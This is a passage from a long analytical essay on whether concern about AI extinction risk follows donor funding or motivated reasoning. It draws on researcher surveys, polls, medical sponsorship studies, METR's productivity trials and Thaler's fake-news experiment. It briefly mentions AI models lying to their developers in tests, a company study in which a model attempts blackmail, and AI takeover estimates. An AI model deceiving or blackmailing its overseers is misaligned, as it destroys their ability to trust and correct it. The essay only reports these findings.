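| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 5% median in 2016 counts against the theory that donors manufactured the alarm, at least among researchers. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority only that year. Over the next seven years funding grew enormously, but the median did not move. It rose after ChatGPT and after Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, and the survey cannot separate those influences. Another survey from the same period, by Zhang and colleagues, found a median of only 2% on a similar question.

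People who quote these numbers often change what they mean. Aaron Scher of MIRI says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", but the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts put the chance of "catastrophic harm" within five years at 10% without further safeguards. Their definition included any event that costs over $100 billion, which could be a cyberattack that kills no one.

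Researchers also tend to worry more about other risks. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in an open-ended question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts could each choose three top concerns for the next five years, and they most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (27%), followed by the centralisation of power (24%).

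These answers are consistent if many researchers accept a version of the risk claim but reject the priority claim. Researchers also disagree on policy. In the 2024 survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but 34% were most optimistic about faster AI progress over the next five years and another 34% about slower progress.

The newest figures come from a much smaller survey of 103 researchers, which the publication Cybernews conducted in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In that survey, 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half of the researchers still expected AI's long-run effect to be good.

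### Are the worried ones answering?

Nine out of ten researchers did not answer the 2024 survey, and the worried ones may have been more likely to reply. An audience at Harvard shows how strong such self-selection can be. Before a public event there on existential risk from AI, the audience's average estimate of the risk was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and came after two more years of progress in AI, but people who choose to attend such an event are not typical.

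AI Impacts took precautions against this. It described its survey as being about progress in AI, without advertising the questions about extinction, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates in 2023. This is reassuring about the characteristics they could compare, but it doesn't show what the people who never replied believe.

In 2024, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, even that large a bias would leave about 26% of all invited researchers at 10% or higher. The median would be well below the published figure, though, so quoting 10% as the view of "AI researchers" claims more than the survey can support.

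A more direct test of affiliation would compare respondents who have ties to effective altruism with those who do not. No published survey of AI researchers appears to do this, but arithmetic gives some idea of what it could show. If one respondent in ten were an effective altruist, and all of them gave at least 10%, then 46% of the others did too. For only 5% of the others to be that worried, effective altruists would have to make up nearly half of the sample. The movement's own survey attracts about 2,000 people across all occupations, so its members could not plausibly make up half of the researchers at AI conferences. Membership therefore does not explain the result, although the movement's influence on people who never joined might explain part of it.

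### Did the idea spread from the movement?

Plenty of outsiders got the argument from insiders, directly or at second hand. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, spoke to AFP at an effective altruism conference in 2026 for a report carried by Khaleej Times. He said he was sceptical when AI became one of the movement's causes, and that he was "totally wrong". He also said that without the movement's pioneers, nobody would take the issue very seriously today. He may be giving them too much credit, given how much ChatGPT did to change minds, but his own case is an example of what the critics describe.

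In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field measured how familiar researchers are with the AI safety community's ideas. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a major AI conference, and 111 responded. Of those, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

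Field compared the average answers of different professions, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

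This is the closest thing to a comparison of insiders and outsiders, and it shows a wide gap. Outsiders mostly think the danger deserves attention, but they lean slightly towards calling it overstated. Safety researchers firmly reject that view. One would expect such a gap if people who believe much more strongly in the danger choose to join the field, or if joining makes their belief much stronger. But Field's percentages imply that only about eight safety researchers took part, and he recruited most of them from the fellowship that paid for his study.

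Field also asked about four concepts from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the reasoning behind premise 4, which 63% of respondents had never heard of or knew only by name. People who knew the concept better were less likely to think that risks are overstated, and Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

His data support this only weakly. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who already fears AI has more reason to read about it. A critic could argue from the same correlation that exposure to the community's writing spreads the fear. Field's most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

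Each participant in the study read a short passage, chosen at random. Three of the passages were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news story that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough for Field to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, or if the argument spread like an infection, the warnings should have had a larger effect. But a short passage is a weak test of either explanation, and only 87 people reached the final questions.

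An outsider's agreement with an argument they heard from an insider is still some evidence if they checked the argument, and stronger evidence if they could easily have rejected it. Bengio and Hinton had the expertise to find mistakes, and good reason to look for them, because the conclusion cast doubt on their life's work. Many survey respondents, by contrast, may have formed an opinion in the minute it took to answer.

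### What the public thinks

More Americans now worry about extinction than do not. In the Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A single poll cannot show whether worry rose or fell during the administration's campaign against effective altruism, but people were already worried beforehand. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The ten-point gap between the polls is not meaningful because their questions differ too much.

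Advocates' advertising and sponsored videos did not create most of the worry behind these majorities, though they may have added to it since early 2023. In 2015, before donors paid for campaigns on any scale, Monmouth University asked Americans whether they worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, and 44% were at least somewhat worried, though Musk and Stephen Hawking had recently made headlines with their own warnings. When Monmouth asked again in January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 55%. Measuring the campaigns' effect would require comparing people who saw the sponsored videos with similar people who did not.

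Groups that campaign on AI also commission polls. NDTV cites one by the AI Policy Institute, in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing it down. News organisations that don't campaign on AI get milder results that point the same way. Interfax reported that 64% of the 2,140 adults in an AP-NORC poll in late September 2026 thought AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

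Public opinion is good evidence that people other than effective altruists fear extinction, but poor evidence that the fear is correct, because few of these people have examined the argument and many may have been influenced by films such as *The Terminator*. Some answers may reflect a general dislike of AI. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio mentions, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years. The belief also seems to have little effect on behaviour. In the YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

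### The outsiders who disagree

Yann LeCun knows the field as well as Bengio and Hinton do, and he thinks the danger of an AI takeover is close to nil. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate as 0%, against about 50% for Hinton and almost 100% for Yudkowsky. These figures come from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and their precision is doubtful. Field cites a post in which LeCun put the chance below 1%. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton agreed in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

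In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek dominance because evolution shaped them to compete, and that a machine would have no such drive unless someone built it in. Pinker makes nearly the same objection to premise 4. The reply to both is that a system might gather power only as a means to something else. LeCun has heard that reply many times, including from his friend Bengio, whom he has often debated, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain his scepticism.

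Two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are frightened of AI, and the third, Yann LeCun, is not. LeCun's interests might explain his view. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and then left to start his own AI company, so he has as much reason to find AI safe as Bengio, who founded LawZero, has to find it dangerous. That is a reason to judge all three by their arguments rather than their reputations.

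LeCun does think AI is dangerous in another way. TVW quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will come to filter almost everything people read and hear. Many of the experts who chose centralisation of power as a top concern would agree with him, and some of them may also give extinction a 10% chance.

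## Do beliefs and findings follow the money?

Bengio, LeCun and many others who argue about AI have a financial stake in the debate. For more than 25 years, medical researchers have studied whether such interests affect findings, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products.

### Funding bias in medicine

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of 75 papers that compared manufacturers' trials of drugs and medical devices with trials that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Manufacturers' trials were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 trials with other sponsors found that a drug worked,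 we would expect about 64 out of 100 manufacturers' trials to do so. The figures for harmful side effects were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

The sponsored trials did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better at hiding from patients and doctors who was getting the real treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias came from something these checks miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several possibilities, including how sponsors frame the question, design the study, choose which results to report and "spin" the conclusions. For example, a company could mislead doctors with a perfectly run trial by testing its drug against too low a dose of a rival's. Conclusions also matched results less often in sponsored trials, which is some evidence of spin.

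*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of the much-cited trials funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Companies choose which drugs to put through expensive trials, so part of the gap may come from choosing well rather than from bias.

Funding does not always push results in the expected direction, either. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, found larger benefits when they had no industry funding. One plausible reason is that companies want to know the truth about a drug before they pay for trials in people. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies concluded in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 others.

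### What a study of AI safety would compare

A drug company earns money if a trial makes its drug look good. Dustin Moskovitz, in contrast, would save money if he learned that AI was safe, because he could stop paying for research on its dangers. But he would also have to admit to an expensive mistake, and the people he funds would lose their income. His grantees therefore probably face more pressure to find danger than he does.

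To measure that pressure, a researcher could choose one question, such as how often a particular AI model lies to its developers in a standard test. She would collect every study of it, including unpublished ones, and sort them by whether the money came from AI safety donors, AI companies or neither. People who hadn't been told who funded each study would then score its results and conclusions separately, because in medical research the conclusions sometimes don't match the results.

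Nobody appears to have published such a study, and it would be hard to do. Most reports of drug trials declare who paid, and many trials of the same drug are similar enough to combine. AI safety researchers rarely repeat one another's experiments, judging by Navaie's small sample, and one foundation supplies so much of the money that there may be few independent studies to compare. For now, anyone who says that the field's findings follow its funding is extrapolating from medicine.

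### The sceptic who controlled the money

The order of events provides some evidence in the meantime. If money produced the belief, the money should have come first.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it began to fund AI safety, started as a critic. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", but that Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, was not a strong opportunity for donors. In a 2012 LessWrong post, he called the institute's argument for its work "both wrong and poorly argued" and thought that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving.

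Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but does not drive the car. He thought developers could build a far more capable AI in the same way, to give advice without acting on it. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone instead built an all-powerful AI agent to pursue a carefully designed "friendly" goal.

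In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said he had gone from sceptic to advocate. Open Philanthropy's longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the dates. In 2012 he had assumed that AI experts ignored the danger because they had strong arguments against it. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people in the field, he began to suspect that most experts were uninterested. He expected them to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed there was a problem, the critics' replies seemed weak, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 settled the matter for him.

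He also gave technical reasons. With deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, understanding why a system does what it does was much harder than he had expected. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, might make agents easier to build than tools.

By early 2015 Karnofsky thought the risk was real. Open Philanthropy then helped fund a research programme run by the Future of Life Institute, and in 2016 he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority. In his case the money followed the belief, and no donor could have bought his change of mind with a grant, because he was making the grants. He wrote his account from memory, but his posts from 2010 and 2012 confirm his earlier view.

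The same account gives some support to critics who blame the movement's social life. Karnofsky writes that as he came to think better of effective altruists, he became more inclined to believe that they had reasoned carefully about AI. His main argument relies on the lack of a good rebuttal from AI researchers, who may simply have had other priorities. The technical reasons are stronger evidence because other researchers could check them without knowing what people in San Francisco thought.

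Karnofsky's reversal also does not show that money had no influence on the beliefs of the people he later funded. After 2016, people who feared AI could increasingly make a living from that fear. Karnofsky could not have done so in 2012 by agreeing with an institute that he thought already had too much money.

### When the FTX money vanished

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, many people in AI safety lost grants they had been counting on. If their belief in AI risk had depended on the money, some of them should have become less worried when they lost it, but nobody seems to have surveyed them before and after.

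The AI Impacts surveys are a poor test of whether losing FTX's money changed researchers' beliefs about AI risk. The median estimate of the probability of catastrophe did not change between 2022 and 2023, but most of the researchers surveyed had never depended on FTX. ChatGPT was also released in the same month that FTX collapsed, so alarm about it could have hidden any drop in concern caused by the loss of grants.

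In *Question just to double-check*, an EA Forum discussion from after the collapse, one commenter still wanted to persuade the movement's largest funders that the chance of doom, if AGI arrived, was well above 35%. The same discussion quotes a survey from the previous year in which four Open Philanthropy staff members estimated the chance that AI would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. Two said 50%, one said 35% and one said 6%. Four people cannot represent a field, but they evidently did not have to agree on a number to work there.

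Even a proper survey would have been a weak test, because other donors were still giving. Someone who had lost an FTX grant could apply to Open Philanthropy, and so would have had as much financial reason as before to believe in the danger.

### Findings that disappoint the funder

Publishing results that funders would rather not hear is better evidence of a researcher's independence than promising to be independent. METR, for example, had published several such results before critics began attacking its funding in September 2026.

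METR says it is funded mainly by donations. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding programme at TED, the conference organisation. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. Some money comes from within the AI safety community, through Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its donors, but its list is incomplete.

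METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It now refuses donations from employees of the leading companies. Under an earlier rule, which METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described on the EA Forum, it would take money from some of these employees, though not senior decision-makers, as long as they supplied less than half its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

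METR's study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that AI tools slowed programmers down. If METR wanted to please donors who fear rapid progress in AI, it would want to show that AI already makes programmers much faster, since faster programmers could build better AI sooner. The study recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

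| Who estimated | Effect of allowing AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers still thought AI had saved them time after it had slowed them down. METR uses free models, but that did not stop it from publishing this result, which was unwelcome both to AI companies and to donors who expect rapid progress. But publishing it did METR little harm. The trial attracted attention, and METR's *Why donate?* lists it among the achievements meant to persuade people to give.

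METR later changed its view of how useful AI was to developers. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now seemed to cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new recruits. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

METR thinks even these figures are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others.

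A critic could object that METR accepted a surprising result in 2025 and then found reasons to raise its estimate towards what its donors would expect. The objection is fair enough to justify checking those reasons, which hold up reasonably well because the developers themselves described what they were doing. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20 hours without it. METR also published the data and called them very weak evidence of how much AI now helps.

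In September 2026 Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, addressed a question that matters more to people who fear a sudden leap in AI: whether AI can speed up its own development without more staff or chips. Tom Cunningham works at METR, which supported the paper financially. The authors use *A* for the efficiency of AI algorithms, *C* for what AI can do and *Ȧ* for the rate at which researchers improve the algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating by itself if

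ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term measures the direct effect of past discoveries, which can make the next one easier or harder to find. The product of the other two measures the effect of a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. If the total is below one, a burst of progress fades unless someone adds more researchers or computing power.

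Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain itself if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each one-point rise has increased productivity by about 9% since companies launched coding agents, so progress is not yet self-sustaining. They also think the effect is growing. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and co-author Parker Whitfill called the calculation very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

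Not all of METR's results are reassuring. Its best-known finding, that the length of task AI can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, is popular with people who expect dramatic change. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled how much each researcher gets done, assuming that the code was no wordier or worse than before. Others at METR disagree with him. The Decoder describes another METR test in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model and made only small contributions.

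This mixture is hard to explain if METR simply reports what its donors want to hear. Donors could still influence its work in subtler ways. For example, their interest in AI that can do research might affect which questions METR chooses to study.

### Prizes for proving the funder wrong

Two funders offered money to people who could change their minds. Two months before FTX collapsed, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that it was "really possible" that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow". Beckstead, who worked at the fund, published his own estimates for entrants to challenge. He thought that if developers built AGI by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its potential.

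The fund promised $500,000 for an argument that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It also offered $200,000 for the best critique of its position, and gave Karnofsky's 2012 post as an example of work that might have won. The organisers acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety would admit a mistake. They therefore arranged for outside forecasters with good records to review some entries and recommend smaller prizes for any the fund had wrongly turned down.

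This was a good test in principle, because the fund had stated its belief in advance and offered money to anyone who changed it. But the fund would have decided who won the largest prizes, and the test was never completed. After the collapse, Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid and suggested that entrants try Open Philanthropy's contest instead.

Schukraft (2023) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy received 135 entries and paid out six prizes.

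| Prize | Winner | Subject of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly outgrow its training |
| $37,500 | Wheaton | AI has less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptive by default |
| $37,500 | Freitas-Groff | What comparable past events suggest about the chance of an AI takeover |
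| $25,000 | Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably not an existential danger |
| $25,000 | Bates | How uncertainty about each step changes an estimate of AI risk |

Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 for a tournament on existential risks, which the funder called the best recent challenge to its own view of AI. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research. Basil Halperin, who shared a first prize, argued against the funder's view and later co-wrote Cunningham's paper on self-improvement, so his argument evidently did not exclude him from METR-funded work.

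It is unclear whether the contest changed the funder's view. According to the EA Forum, the judges looked for entries that changed their beliefs, so the winners may have had some effect. But Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and had liked some entries for arguing clearly for a view they rejected. The Future Fund's rules would have required published estimates from before and after the contest, but Open Philanthropy did not publish them.

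The foundation's spending on AI safety has risen steeply since, but this does not show that the judges ignored the winners. A funder that lowered its estimate of catastrophe from 10% to 5% would still have good reason to spend heavily on preventing it, and AI became much more capable after 2023.

### Giving up money to warn

Some people have warned about AI at a cost to themselves. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later said it would not take them. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before he fully owned his shares.

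This is good evidence that both men meant what they said, and it should matter most to a listener who had suspected greed. If the listener in the earlier Bayesian example suspected only a money bias, learning that an expert had given up a fortune should raise her belief in the danger from 27% most of the way back to 43%.

Sincere people can still be wrong. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transport worker in New York, plainly believed that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011, since he spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing it.

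Giving up shares also doesn't undo other influences, such as what Coxon learned in London's rationalist circles, where he spent his formative years, according to Talking Points Memo. Speaking out can also bring rewards other than money. DataRepublican put his resignation post at more than 170 million views. There is no sign that he resigned for the attention, but anyone who worries about motives should consider fame as well as salary.

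Public resignations are also a poor guide to what insiders think on average. An employee who puts the chance of disaster at 1% has little reason to give up a fortune and no reason to announce that she is staying, so outsiders mostly hear from those frightened enough to leave. A safety researcher who turned down a large grant because she no longer believed in the danger would deserve as much credit for honesty as Kokotajlo, but her decision would be no better as evidence that AI is safe than his resignation is as evidence that it is dangerous.

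### Researchers on company payrolls

AI companies also pay for research, and some of the findings favor them. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) tested Google's AI tools on 96 of the company's engineers and found that the tools cut the time for a complex task by about 21%. They noted that the estimate was uncertain and might not apply to other tools or settings.

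Google's trial and METR's first trial differed in their tasks as well as their funding. Google found that its AI made programmers faster when they all did a task the researchers had chosen. METR, an independent group, found that AI made developers slower when they worked on their own projects, which they knew extremely well. The contrast looks like funding bias, but the choice of task can also matter a great deal. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports a trial of GitHub's coding assistant in which programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as possible. Becker and colleagues put the speed-up at 56% and point out that AI models had probably seen many similar programs in training.

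This does not rule out Google's financial interest as an explanation, because a sponsor can influence a result by choosing the task. Google and METR could test this by running the same experiment on the same kind of developer. If Google still found a much larger benefit, that interest would be a more likely explanation.

This test is harder to apply to company research on AI's dangers, because critics disagree about what the companies want. A paper in which Anthropic's own model attempts blackmail works against the company's interest if it wants customers to feel safe, but serves that interest if fear is good marketing, as Kayser-Bril and others argue. A critic who calls both reassuring and frightening results self-serving leaves the company no way to show that it is honest.

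Some researchers take money from both donors and AI companies. Epoch AI says most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but it has also had contracts with companies such as Google and worked with OpenAI on a mathematics benchmark. Evidence of rapid progress could please both its donors, who may prefer evidence that AI is dangerous, and its corporate clients, who may prefer evidence that AI is useful. Epoch's reports of rapid progress therefore deserve closer checking than its reports of obstacles.

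## How motivated reasoning can be told from honest disagreement

Motivated reasoning does not require a financial interest. A researcher with no grant and no shares in an AI company can still want AI to be dangerous, or want it to be safe, because she has said publicly for years that it is. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of the early research, the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

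Kunda argued that people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and give up the conclusion if they can't. The bias enters while they are building the case, because they search their memories for facts that help and don't notice that they would have remembered different facts if they had wanted a different answer. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity". An alignment researcher might correctly recall every experiment in which a model deceived its developers, and a sceptic might correctly recall every forecast of disaster that failed.

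One of Kunda's experiments shows how hard it is to detect motivated reasoning. She gave people an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. That difference alone doesn't prove motivated reasoning, because the heavy consumers may already have had reasons to think caffeine was safe. But men who consumed a lot of caffeine presumably had the same reasons, and they found the article as convincing as other men did. The women also differed only when the article described the health risks as serious, so the doubt came from the people with something to lose.

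For AI, it is difficult to find a group with as little at stake as the men had. Extinction would affect everybody, and most people who know the subject well have a career or a reputation that depends on it.

Kunda also reviewed evidence that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their views to others. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, this expectation reduced bias only if people had it before they saw the evidence. Public debates about AI mostly come too late to have this effect, since the speakers formed their opinions years before anyone challenged them.

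### How two honest readers can disagree

In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one that it did not. Each side found more fault with the study that contradicted it, and each came away more convinced of its original view. Kunda acknowledged that this apparent bias could have another explanation, since each side might simply have found one of the studies less plausible given what it already believed.

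Suppose two people both think there is a 50% chance that a new AI model deceives its developers. They read the same study, which concludes that it does. One thinks that studies of this kind get the right answer 90% of the time, and the other thinks 55%. The first reader should now be 90% confident:

P(deceptive | study) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The same calculation leaves the second reader at 55%. The two readers started with the same belief and read the same study, but they are now 35 points apart, though neither is biased. An onlooker could easily conclude that the second reader was explaining away bad news.

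Honest readers can also move further apart when they agree about how reliable the study is. Suppose both think it 90% reliable, but one starts out 50% confident in its conclusion and the other 1%. The first rises to 90% and the second to about 8%, so the gap grows from 49 points to 82.

Asking why readers trust a study to different degrees doesn't help either, because the difference can follow from what they believed before. For example, an unknown laboratory might be equally likely to be careful, and right 90% of the time, or careless, and right half the time. If it reports that a model is dangerous, a reader who already thought this 95% likely should now put the chance that the laboratory is careful at 63%, while a reader who thought it 5% likely should put that chance at 22%. Both are being sensible, just as it is sensible to doubt a thermometer that reads 60°C in a living room.

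In 2019 the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in *Nature Climate Change* that much of the research on climate change opinion that seemed to show people protecting their politics would look the same if those people wanted the truth but disagreed about which sources to trust.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, found the same weakness in two standard experiments, both of which change more than what people want to believe. In one, everyone reads about identical research methods, but some participants hear that the result suits their party and others hear that it does not. In the other, everyone reads identical information, but some are told that a friendly source endorses it and others that a hostile source does. A sceptic who thinks less of a test after hearing that an AI model failed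 it may be protecting her opinion, or she may reason that surprising results often come from faulty tests. An effective altruist who accepts a reassurance from Yoshua Bengio but not from Marc Andreessen may be loyal to his own side, or he may trust Andreessen less because Andreessen invests in AI.

AI safety researchers may accept frightening experiments and pick holes in comforting ones, and sceptics may do the reverse. Neither pattern is enough to show motivated reasoning, because honest people who started with different beliefs would behave this way too.

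### A message that should teach nobody anything

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, got around the problem by giving people a message from which an unbiased person would learn nothing. If they react to it anyway, their starting beliefs can't be the reason.

Michael Thaler, an economist, asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers. For example, he told them that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received either a message that the true answer was greater than their guess or a message that it was less. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, but participants did not know which. They had to estimate the chance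 that it came from True News, and accurate estimates raised their chance of winning $10.

Consider a participant who receives the message "greater". She has just said that the truth is equally likely to lie above or below her guess. From her point of view, then, True News had a 50% chance of sending this message, and so did Fake News. If *p* was her estimate that the source was True News before she read the message, her estimate afterwards should be

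P(True News | "greater") = (*p* × 0.5) / (*p* × 0.5 + (1 − *p*) × 0.5) = *p*

The message "less" should also leave her at *p*. This holds for both a Republican who guessed 80 and a Democrat who guessed 40, because each gets a message about their own guess.

The main analysis covered 897 people who preferred one party to the other. On average, they thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be True News when it suited their party than when it did not. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics, including climate change and gun laws, and it was larger among strong partisans. Trust in messages about neutral matters, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants, having registered his predictions beforehand, and got the same results.

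Participants also trusted the false messages more than the true ones, by 6 points. Thaler attributes this to the same wishes having already influenced their guesses. If a Republican's guess about murders under Obama was too high, the true message was "less", which he did not want to hear.

Thaler checked several other explanations. People might have misunderstood what kind of guess he wanted, but the effect was about the same among those whose answers left equal room for error on both sides. They might have been cheering for their party without believing what they said, but when he let some of them guess again, they were more likely to move in their party's direction. He could not entirely rule out that seeing the question again made people think harder and brought out a more partisan belief they already held.

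### A version for AI risk

Thaler points out that researchers can use his method on almost any factual question with a numerical answer. Nobody appears to have used it on beliefs about AI risk, but the experiment would not be hard to design. A researcher could recruit AI safety researchers, staff at AI companies, accelerationists, and machine-learning academics with no ties to those groups. She would ask everyone questions whose answers few people know, such as how often a particular model lied to its developers in an obscure test, or what share of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeeded.

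If AI safety researchers trusted "greater than you guessed" more than "less than you guessed", while the unaffiliated academics trusted both messages equally, critics would have much better evidence of bias than a map of grants. If accelerationists trusted "less than you guessed" more, that would be equally good evidence that they were biased. Since everyone would answer the same questions, the researcher could also tell which group was more biased.

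People could be motivated to believe that AI is dangerous even if they don't want it to be. The beliefs that Thaler's participants favoured supported their political identities but were not always cheerful. Republicans, for example, were inclined to believe that murders had risen. A person who has warned about AI for ten years also has an identity to support. People within the field could still hope for different answers. A researcher who has invented a way to stop models from lying, for example, presumably hopes that it works. So the experimenter would have to write down which answer she expected each group to prefer before collecting any data.

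She also could not ask about the chance of extinction, because she would have no way to check the answers. She would have to assume that people who are biased about tests of existing models are also biased about extinction.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether the two sides disagree because they have not heard each other's best arguments, which is a simpler explanation than bias. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes the results of the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future.

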